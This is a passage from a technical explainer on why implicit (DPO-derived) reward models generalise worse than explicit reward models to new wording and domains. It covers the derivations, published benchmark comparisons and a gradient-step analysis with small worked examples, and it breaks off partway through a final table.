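# How implicit reward models generalise when trained by gradient descent on limited data

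## Two ways to get a reward from a language model

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which ought to be higher for a better response. Developers use that number as the training signal in reinforcement learning and to pick the best of many sampled answers. The reward model is typically an adapted language model, and two adaptations are common. An explicit reward model has a small extra output layer that computes the score from the network's internal representation of the text. An implicit reward model computes the score without any added parts, by comparing the probability the language model assigns to the response with the probability a fixed reference model assigns to it.

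Both kinds of reward model can start from the same network and train on the same data with the same loss. But Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that implicit reward models were less accurate on unfamiliar data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attributed the gap to implicit reward models relying more heavily on the particular words of a response.

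The training material is preference data, in which each item has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. One widely used set, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two alternative replies and a label showing which one a person preferred. Labels in this kind of data show which reply is better, but not by how much.

### What each model computes

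A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. It computes the next token's probabilities in two stages. A large neural network first turns the text so far into a vector of $D$ numbers, the hidden representation $\mathbf{h}$. Then comes the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{U}$, which has one row of $D$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's row with $\mathbf{h}$ is that token's raw score, and the softmax function (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product over its tokens:

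$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{U}\,\mathbf{h}_{x,y_{<k}}\big)_{y_k}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters, $y_k$ for the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before it.

The explicit reward model drops $\mathbf{U}$ and puts a single vector $\mathbf{u}$ of $D$ adjustable numbers in its place. Its score is the inner product of $\mathbf{u}$ with the representation of the full prompt and response:

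$$r_{\mathrm{EX}}(x,y)=\langle \mathbf{u},\mathbf{h}_{x,y}\rangle$$

The implicit reward model keeps $\mathbf{U}$, and its score is

$$r_{\mathrm{IM}}(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before this training. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score splits into one term per token: how much more (or less) probable that token has become, in logarithms, given everything before it. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, scores models of this kind with exactly that sum and leaves out $\beta$, which is harmless because a positive constant rescales every score and changes no ranking. Other researchers use the separate terms as rewards for individual tokens, a practice that *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*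 (2026) reviews and builds on.

The explicit score depends on the response's words only through the final vector $\mathbf{h}_{x,y}$, so two responses with nearly the same vector get nearly the same score. The implicit score also depends on the tokens directly, because each token selects the row of $\mathbf{U}$ used at its position. Two responses with the same meaning but no words in common therefore use different rows.

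There is a difference in size as well. Much of the theory on this subject assumes fixed representations, meaning that training changes only the last layer and leaves the rest of the network alone. With $D=2{,}000$ and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the explicit model then has 2,000 numbers to adjust and the implicit one has 200 million. (A newer design, the generative verifier, keeps $\mathbf{U}$ but asks the language model whether the response is good and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score.)

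### The loss they share

To learn from comparisons, one needs a rule that converts two scores into a predicted preference. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a lead of about 2.2 gives 90%. Training minimises the average, over all the preference pairs, of

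$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss shrinks as the chosen response's reward rises relative to the rejected response's, but it stays above zero for any finite difference. Training with this loss is ordinary reward-model training when the reward is $r_{\mathrm{EX}}$, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) when it is $r_{\mathrm{IM}}$. DPO was introduced as a way to train a language model rather than to build a scorer.

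### Where the implicit reward comes from

The log-ratio looks arbitrary until one sees its origin. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits an explicit reward model and then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

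The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution to this problem and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the policy.

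Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation of the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$. The reward term fits inside the logarithm, giving $\ln\big[\pi/(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big]$. The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it adds up to some number $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ instead of one. Divide it by $Z(x)$, call the result $\pi^*$, and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\ln Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best language model for the reward $r$ is

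$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The term $\beta\ln Z(x)$ therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it drops out. What is left contains only probabilities that a language model can supply, so Rafailov and colleagues substitute the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, for the unknown $\pi^*$ and minimise

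$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

A small example shows the scale of these numbers. Take $\beta=0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. Suppose training raises the chosen response from probability 0.02 to 0.04 and lowers the rejected one from 0.03 to 0.015. Then:

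- the chosen response has reward $0.1\times\ln(0.04/0.02)\approx+0.069$;
- the rejected response has reward $0.1\times\ln(0.015/0.03)\approx-0.069$;
- the predicted preference for the chosen response is $\sigma(0.139)\approx 0.535$.

Although the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of four, the prediction is still close to 50%. With $\beta=0.5$, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same probabilities give 67%. With $\beta=0.03$, the value that Lin and colleagues used, they give 51%. To reach 90% at $\beta=0.1$, the odds would have to change by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. Small changes per token can produce this factor because they multiply. If both responses are 100 tokens long, it is enough for each token in the chosen response to become about 12% more probable and each token in the rejected response about 10% less.

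In this example, training also lowered the combined probability of all the other possible responses to the prompt from 0.95 to 0.945. Probabilities must add up to one, so an implicit reward model cannot raise the score of every response at once, whereas an explicit model can.

### What a model can represent and what training finds

Rafailov and colleagues proved that the implicit form can express the same patterns of preference as the explicit form. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal language model. If the reference model gives every response some positive probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*,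 preference data of this kind identify a reward only up to a prompt-only shift, so nothing is lost by ignoring that shift.

The proof assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution over responses, but a real network with finitely many parameters can't represent all of them. Still, the theorem supports the common view that the implicit reward matches an explicit one in the limit, and that view would be hard to dispute if there were unlimited comparisons covering every response.

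Real preference datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. They don't directly constrain the rewards for the rest, so a great many reward functions can fit every training pair and still disagree about all other responses. Rafailov and colleagues listed as an open question how their method generalises beyond the training distribution compared with using an explicit reward function. Their early evidence came from the quality of generated summaries, not from how well the two kinds of reward rank responses.

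Which of the many fitting functions does training arrive at? Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, surveys the research on this question for neural networks in general. When a network has more parameters than training examples, many settings of the parameters fit the data and most of them generalise badly. Gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, nevertheless tends to end up at settings that generalise well. Researchers call this tendency its implicit bias. (The word "implicit" has nothing to do with implicit rewards here.)

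The explicit reward model is simple enough to solve when its representations are fixed. Each training pair then matters only through the difference vector $\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+}-\mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}$, and a vector $\mathbf{u}$ ranks the pair correctly when its inner product with that difference is positive. If the only training pair has difference $(2,1)$, then $\mathbf{u}=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{u}=(2,1)$ both rank it correctly. On an unseen pair with difference $(-1,3)$, $(1,0)$ gives $-1$ and ranks the pair incorrectly, while $(2,1)$ gives $+1$ and ranks it correctly. Gradient descent started from zero moves $\mathbf{u}$ only along $(2,1)$, so the learned vector ranks this unseen pair correctly. The same vector would incorrectly rank an unseen pair with difference $(1,-3)$.

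Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, established the general rule. If some $\mathbf{u}$ ranks all the training pairs correctly, gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the max-margin separator, which divides chosen from rejected with the widest gap:

$$\mathbf{u}^*=\arg\min_{\mathbf{u}}\|\mathbf{u}\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad\langle\mathbf{u},\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+}-\mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}\rangle\ge 1\ \text{for every training pair}$$

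Convergence to $\mathbf{u}^*$ is very slow, with the distance shrinking roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Reward models often train for only one or two passes over the data, so the limit describes where training is heading rather than the finished model. However, Vardi cites a proof that training reaches good margins on most of the examples much sooner.

That rule covers a model whose parameters are the vector $\mathbf{u}$ itself. If the parameters produce the score in a different way, gradient descent can converge to a different solution, even if the set of available functions stays the same. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares fully connected and convolutional multi-layer networks without any nonlinearity. Both can compute every linear function of their input and nothing else, and their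 training problems have the same best solutions. Assuming that training drives the loss to zero and settles on a direction, the fully connected network converges to the max-margin separator at any depth. The convolutional network tends towards a separator built from only a few frequencies, and this tendency is stronger in deeper networks.

Explicit and implicit reward models also compute scores from their parameters in different ways. The parallel is not exact, because real reward models are finite and nonlinear and may not share the same set of functions. But it shows that two models need not rank new responses alike just because they can represent the same preferences and were trained on the same pairs.

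### Measuring generalisation

The standard yardstick is accuracy on pairs that were not in the training set. For a set $\mathcal{S}$ of preference pairs,

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal{S}}(r)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{S}}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+)=r(x,y^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the condition holds and zero if not. A correct ranking earns a full point and a tie earns half. Six correct rankings, two ties and two errors make 0.7. Before any training, an implicit reward model equals its own reference model, every reward is zero, every pair is a tie, and accuracy is exactly 0.5. Values below 0.5 are possible and mean that the model ranks more pairs backwards than forwards. Accuracy ignores the reward margin, the absolute difference between the two scores, so a lead of 0.001 counts for as much as a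 lead of 10.

The result depends heavily on where the test pairs come from. In-distribution testing uses held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. Under a token-level shift, the test responses mean much the same as the training responses but use different words. Razin and colleagues produced such shifts by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses in UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or translate them into French or Spanish. Under a domain shift, the subject changes, for instance when a reward model trained on chat has to rank mathematical solutions or code. The same test can fall into different categories depending on the training data. Razin and colleagues count one set of maths problems as a domain shift for models trained on chat and as a token-level shift for models trained on other maths problems.

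Lin and colleagues classify distribution shifts differently. Their prompt shift changes the distribution of prompts, and their response shift keeps the prompts but takes the responses from a different language model. Those responses may well differ in content and quality as well as wording, so a drop in accuracy under a response shift is harder to attribute to wording than a drop under paraphrasing.

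## Comparisons on public preference data

Lin and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of explicit and implicit reward models on unfamiliar data. They trained both types from each of three instruction-tuned networks (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B), using one of three datasets each time. UltraFeedback contains responses from several language models, labelled by GPT-4. Arena is a smaller set of conversations in which users compared two chatbots. The third dataset is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH).

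They then tested every reward model on held-out pairs from its own training set and on five other datasets: the other two training sets, Nectar (chat), WebGPT (answers to questions, written using a web browser) and a set of summaries. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. The last two columns also average over the five other datasets.

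| Network | Training set | Explicit, familiar data | Implicit, familiar data | Explicit, unfamiliar data | Implicit, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
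| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on familiar data, about what chance would give, and over 90% on unfamiliar data. Three networks, three training sets and three seeds make 27 comparisons, so 52% presumably means 14 of them. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit model did worse under distribution shift by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

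Most of the drop on unfamiliar data is common to both types. Averaged over the whole table, the explicit models fall from 76.6% to 66.3% and the implicit models from 76.7% to 63.5%. Both types lose more than ten points, and the implicit models lose just under three points more than the explicit ones.

The most informative results are those where the implicit model leads on familiar data but trails on unfamiliar data. With Gemma-7B trained on HH, it leads by 3.6 points and trails by 2.0. Both 7B networks show the same pattern when trained on Arena. If implicit reward models were simply worse at learning preferences, they should trail on familiar data too.

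### Weaknesses in the design

Lin and colleagues trained the explicit models for one pass over the data with a learning rate (which scales each update) of $5\times10^{-6}$, and the implicit models for two passes at $1\times10^{-6}$. They had searched for settings separately for each type, chosen those with the best held-out accuracy on UltraFeedback, and reused them for the other training sets.

Separate tuning is defensible, since identical settings might have handicapped one type. But the implicit models may have done worse because of their settings, such as the second pass over the data, rather than their reward type. In the search, the implicit Gemma-7B model's held-out accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 80.5% across settings, a spread nearly as wide as the average gap on unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues report no accuracy on unfamiliar data for the settings they rejected, so their experiment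 can't show whether other settings would have closed the gap. The later matched experiments of Razin and colleagues are better evidence on this point.

The two types of model tie overall on familiar data (52%), but the results vary between datasets. On UltraFeedback, the dataset used for tuning, the explicit Gemma models lead by more than 2.5 points. On Arena and HH, the implicit model leads in three of the six rows. Some of this variation is noise. For Gemma-7B on Arena, the standard deviation across seeds is over 3 points for both types. Even so, the explicit model leads in all nine rows on unfamiliar data, while the lead on familiar data changes from row to row.

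Averages over five test sets also hide some exceptions. Lin and colleagues list every test set separately for Gemma-2B, and the implicit model beats the explicit one on four of the fifteen unfamiliar ones, once by less than a tenth of a point. It did about a point better than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and Nectar after training on Arena, but about five points worse on Nectar and Arena after training on HH.

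When these separate figures are simply averaged, the explicit reward model leads by 0.8 points after training on Arena and 2.4 points after training on HH, but the main table gives leads of 3.0 and 4.4. Lin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The explicit model is ahead either way, but the size of the gap for this network is less certain than the small variation between seeds would suggest.

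Moving from the training dataset to an "unfamiliar" one changes the prompts, the language models that wrote the responses and often the labeller, all at once. Some test sets are also not wholly new. Nectar takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data, both of which served as training sets.

To separate the changes, Lin and colleagues ran two controlled tests with Gemma-2B. For the prompt shift they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with labels from the same annotators throughout. For the response shift they kept UltraFeedback's test prompts, had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, and asked GPT-4 to label the pairs. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests. (It also produced a better language model when they used each reward model to label data for further training.)

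However, the prompt test also changes the responses, because a summary of a news article uses different words from a summary of a Reddit post. Neither test can therefore show whether new wording or new subject matter causes the harm. All of these experiments use English text and cover chat, instruction-following or summarisation, with no training on mathematics or code.

### Benchmarks of released models

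Most of the other public evidence comes from benchmarks, which score reward models that other people have trained and released. These benchmarks cover many more models and a wider range of subjects than Lin and colleagues could.

The first comparison, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), tested over 80 models. It measures how often a reward model scores a verified better response above a worse one, and has four main sections. Chat pairs thorough answers with weaker ones, and Chat Hard uses trick questions and subtly wrong answers. Safety checks that the model scores a refusal above a harmful answer, but not above an answer to a harmless question. Reasoning pairs correct mathematics and code with faulty versions. A fifth section, Prior Sets, collects test pairs from older datasets of human preferences.

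DPO-trained models did well on Chat and badly on Prior Sets. The largest Tülu 2 DPO model (70 billion parameters) scored 97.5% on Chat, level with the leading explicit models, but 52.8% on Prior Sets, where guessing gives 50%. Lambert and colleagues also scored three Qwen chat models by their implicit rewards, and these got between 41% and 43% on Prior Sets, while the leading explicit models got between 71% and 75%. Some explicit models had an unfair advantage because they had trained on other parts of the datasets used in Prior Sets. The explicit Starling models had not, and the larger one still scored 71.4%.

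On Chat Hard, however, the implicit reward of Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70.2%, while the larger Starling model, which ranked well ahead overall, scored 57.2%. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the results showed that the ranking of the two types depends on the test.

By contrast, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that, among nearly 40 models, the DPO models did better overall than their explicit counterparts. The benchmark tests whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores style. The same language model writes both responses in each pair, and the rejected one contains a subtle mistake. Each response comes in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting, so a wrong answer can look more polished than the right one.

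In one example, the correct answer explains Schrödinger's cat by "quantum superposition", and the wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead. An explicit reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. An implicit reward may plausibly do better on such pairs, because the changed word directly contributes its own term to the score. This is a guess, though, and comparing finished models is a poor way to test it.

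Explicit models again do better on *RMGAP*, a more recent benchmark that measures whether a reward model can tell which style of answer a prompt calls for. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same task, which differ in features such as formality, length and technical level. Each response is paired with a prompt for which it is the most suitable of the four. For instance, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for wording to use in a legal document, and a long, casual one with a request to explain the crime to teenagers. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses.

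The paper's most useful comparison is between two reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter network. The explicit model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, while the implicit one, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, ranked 55.4% correctly. In picking the best of four responses, where guessing gives 25%, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%. The other DPO model in the test, Zephyr-7B-Beta, ranked 54.5% of pairs correctly. Seven of the eight explicit models, all of similar size, scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. The eighth, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50.0%, which is no better than chance.

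*RMGAP* also words each prompt in three ways and measures how often a reward model ranks the four responses in the same order for all three. The DPO models did so in 56% and 59% of cases, about as often as the better explicit models. Only the prompts are reworded, while the implicit reward is summed over the tokens of the responses, which stay the same. Implicit rewards could therefore still depend heavily on the wording of responses.

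Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, did alter the responses, but they measured confidence and not accuracy. They computed the probability that a reward model gives to the better response in a pair, changed the text in a way meant to preserve its meaning, and computed the probability again. Five of their changes affect the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five affect the responses:

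- replacing words with synonyms;
- expanding the text;
- adding Markdown structure;
- translating it;
- translating and restructuring it together.

The comparisons report the average drop in confidence divided by its standard deviation, along with a test of whether the drop could be due to chance.

On chat pairs, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 DPO model showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, apparently the only other DPO model among the 26 tested, had the two largest losses: 0.77 for expanded responses and 0.91 for Markdown. Two models at opposite extremes are weak evidence about implicit rewards in general. A model with steady confidence can also be inaccurate, since one that guesses both before and after a change has no confidence to lose.

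According to Zang and colleagues' figures, 17 of the 21 explicit models lost a significant amount of confidence when synonyms replaced words in the responses. Any advantage explicit rewards have in handling rewording is therefore a matter of degree.

### Why leaderboards cannot isolate the reward type

The DPO models on these leaderboards are mostly chat models trained to write good answers, and the benchmark's creators computed their implicit rewards afterwards. The explicit reward models were built to score answers. The two groups also differ in their starting networks and training data, either of which can matter more than the reward type.

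Two versions of Zephyr-7B show how much the training data alone can change an implicit reward model's score. Both were trained with DPO from the same network and differ only in how the developers filtered the UltraFeedback pairs. Lambert and colleagues measured 74.3% for one and 61.0% for the other on Safety, a difference of 13 points. The gap between the two Tulu-3 models on *RMGAP* is smaller, about 7 points. The Tulu-3 models are a better comparison than most because they share a network, but they are still a single pair of released models, and their developers had no need to match the data and settings.

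Lin and colleagues ran their own Gemma-2B models on RewardBench and found that whether the explicit or implicit model scored higher depended on the training data. They used the same network throughout and kept the settings for each type fixed. The explicit model beat the implicit one by 69.4% to 63.8% when trained on UltraFeedback and by 68.5% to 61.6% when trained on HH, but the implicit model won by 60.1% to 56.3% when trained on Arena. On the Reasoning section alone, the implicit model led by nearly 12 points after training on Arena and trailed by 11 points after training on UltraFeedback.

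A leaderboard's implicit reward sometimes differs from the quantity that DPO trained, because computing that quantity requires the reference model, which developers do not always release. When it is missing, Zang and colleagues set the reference probability to 1, which leaves $\beta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This score falls with every extra token. If each token has probability 0.5, a 100-token response scores about $-69\beta$ and a 200-token response about $-139\beta$. With a reference model that assigned the same probabilities, both responses would score zero.

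## What one gradient step does to an unseen response

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the reward type. Razin and colleagues hold everything else equal and derive algebraically how much one gradient update on a single training pair changes the score of another response. They assume fixed representations, so the update changes only the vector $\mathbf{u}$ in the explicit model and only the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{U}$ in the implicit one.

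Let the training pair be $(x,y^+,y^-)$ and the unseen prompt and response $(\bar x,\bar y)$. The loss $-\ln\sigma(z)$ has slope $-\sigma(-z)$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$\eta\,g\,\big(\nabla r(x,y^+)-\nabla r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad g=\sigma\big(r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^+)\big)$$

The factor $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong preference. It shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead, so a pair that the model has already learned has little further effect. For a small step, any other score changes by the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters:

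$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\big\langle\nabla r(\bar x,\bar y),\;\nabla r(x,y^+)-\nabla r(x,y^-)\big\rangle$$

This formula covers both types of reward model, which differ only in the gradients that go into it.

### The explicit update

The explicit score is $\langle\mathbf{u},\mathbf{h}\rangle$, and its gradient with respect to $\mathbf{u}$ is simply $\mathbf{h}$. Therefore

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{EX}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle\mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y},\;\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+}-\mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

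The equality is exact because the score is linear in $\mathbf{u}$. An unseen response's score rises if its representation has a larger inner product with the chosen response's representation than with the rejected one's. If a paraphrase has nearly the same representation as the original, their scores change by nearly the same amount.

Razin and colleagues expect explicit reward models to generalise to new wording because earlier work found that hidden representations encode meaning. The formula doesn't guarantee this. If a network's hidden representations grouped responses by length or tone, the same update would reward length or tone.

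### The implicit update

The reference model is frozen, so only $\ln\pi_\theta$ contributes to the implicit reward's gradient, with one term per token. To make a token $a$ more probable in a context with representation $\mathbf{h}$ and next-token probabilities $p$, gradient descent adds a multiple of $\mathbf{h}$ to row $a$ of $\mathbf{U}$ and subtracts a multiple of $\mathbf{h}$ from every row in proportion to its token's current probability. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\mathbf{U}$ is $(\mathbf{e}_a-p)\,\mathbf{h}^\top$, where $\mathbf{e}_a$ has a one at $a$ and zeros elsewhere.

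The inner product of two such matrices splits into a part for the tokens and a part for the representations:

$$\big\langle(\mathbf{e}_a-p)\mathbf{h}^\top,\;(\mathbf{e}_b-q)\mathbf{k}^\top\big\rangle=\langle\mathbf{e}_a-p,\;\mathbf{e}_b-q\rangle\cdot\langle\mathbf{h},\mathbf{k}\rangle$$

Adding up all the token pairs gives the implicit update:

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{IM}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^+)\big\langle\mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+_{<l}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^-)\big\langle\mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\mathbf{h}_{x,y^-_{<l}}\big\rangle\Big]+O(\eta^2)$$

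The index $k$ runs over the positions in the unseen response and $l$ over those in the training response. $\beta$ is squared because it multiplies both the reward in the loss and the reward being examined. If every response has 100 tokens, the sums contain 20,000 terms, whereas the explicit update has two.

Each representation in this formula describes the text *before* a token. The explicit score depends on the representation of the complete response, which never appears in the formula. For a one-word response, the implicit update uses only the representation of the prompt.

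The token coefficient $\rho$ is where the words come in. Let $a$ be the token at position $k$ of the unseen response and $p$ the next-token probabilities there. Let $b$ and $q$ be the token and the probabilities at position $l$ of the training response. Then

$$\rho_{k,l}=\langle\mathbf{e}_a-p,\;\mathbf{e}_b-q\rangle=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-q(a)-p(b)+\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}p(v)\,q(v)$$

- $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is one if the tokens match and zero otherwise.
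- $q(a)$ is how probable the unseen response's token would have been at the training position.
- $p(b)$ is how probable the training token would have been at the unseen position.
- The final sum is the overlap: it is large when both contexts strongly predict the same tokens.

### When the coefficient turns negative

The coefficient always lies between −2 and 2. If the tokens match, it can't be negative, because it equals $(1-p(a))(1-q(a))$ plus the overlap on all other tokens. A word that the unseen response has in common with the chosen response therefore raises its reward, provided that the two contexts have representations with a positive inner product. If the tokens differ, the coefficient is negative whenever $q(a)+p(b)$ exceeds the overlap. Some cases show the range:

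| Tokens | Contexts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Each gives the token probability 0.1, with no other overlap | 0.81 |
| Same | Each gives the token probability 0.99 | about 0 |
| Different | Identical, with probability 0.5 for each of the two tokens | −0.5 |
| Different | Unrelated, and neither token is likely in the other's context | about 0 |
| Different | Identical, with nearly all the probability on a third token | about 1 |
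| Different | Each is certain of the other's token | −2 |

The third row matters most for paraphrases. Two words that could replace each other in the same context, as synonyms often can, compete for probability, so making one more likely makes the other less likely.

We should expect negative coefficients for different tokens. If the model sampled both tokens from its own probabilities, $\mathbf{e}_a$ would average to $p$ and $\mathbf{e}_b$ to $q$, so the coefficient would average zero. Coefficients for matching tokens are never negative, so those for different tokens must average zero or less.

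In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) computed these coefficients within and between the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt, and found them mostly positive across three models and two datasets. A few large negative values can still occur among many small positive ones. They report that, for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between representations from different responses are positive. If this is typical, the coefficient determines the sign of nearly every term in the implicit update. For responses outside the training pair, however, they found the coefficients' usual signs hard to predict.

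### A four-word example

Suppose a single prompt has a representation of length 1, and the model answers it with one word: "yes" with probability 0.4, "sure" with 0.3, "no" with 0.2 or "never" with 0.1. The overlap of this distribution with itself is $0.16+0.09+0.04+0.01=0.30$. The model then takes one gradient step on a preference for "yes" over "no". The last column of the table is the coefficient with "yes" minus the coefficient with "no". Multiplying this difference by the common positive factor $\eta g\beta^2$ gives the change in implicit reward.

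| Word | Probability | Coefficient with "yes" | Coefficient with "no" | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| sure | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The model has learned to prefer "yes" to "no", but its implicit rewards for "sure" and "never" have changed by the same amount. On a test pair where "sure" is the chosen response and "never" the rejected one, the two rewards are therefore tied, which counts as half a point.

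This happens because the step adds to the row for "yes", subtracts from the row for "no", and doesn't change the other two rows. The raw scores of "sure" and "never" stay the same, so their probabilities fall only because the total in the softmax has grown. If the step raises the raw score of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1, the new probabilities are about 0.432, 0.293, 0.177 and 0.098, in the table's order. "Sure" and "never" each lose just over 2% of their previous probability. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word responses, a tie like this remains after any number of steps.

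Each of the two unseen words changes by the probability of "no" minus the probability of "yes", so the direction of the change doesn't depend on what the words mean. If "no" had started out more likely than "yes", both would have risen.

The implicit model can still generalise to another prompt, where the reward of "yes" increases relative to that of "no" by $2\langle\mathbf{h}_{\bar x},\mathbf{h}_x\rangle$, in the same units. When *Unintentional Unalignment* examined prompts from one part of a dataset that asks models whether they agree with a statement, every such inner product was positive for all three models. In this example, the preference for agreement does not transfer to responses that use different words.

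An explicit model gives each complete answer its own representation. Suppose these have two dimensions and that the network places "sure" near "yes" and "never" near "no". The difference between the representations of "yes" and "no" is then $(0.7,-0.7)$, and the changes, up to the factor $\eta g$, are as follows:

| Word | Representation | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | (0.9, 0.1) | +0.56 |
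| sure | (0.8, 0.2) | +0.42 |
| no | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.42 |
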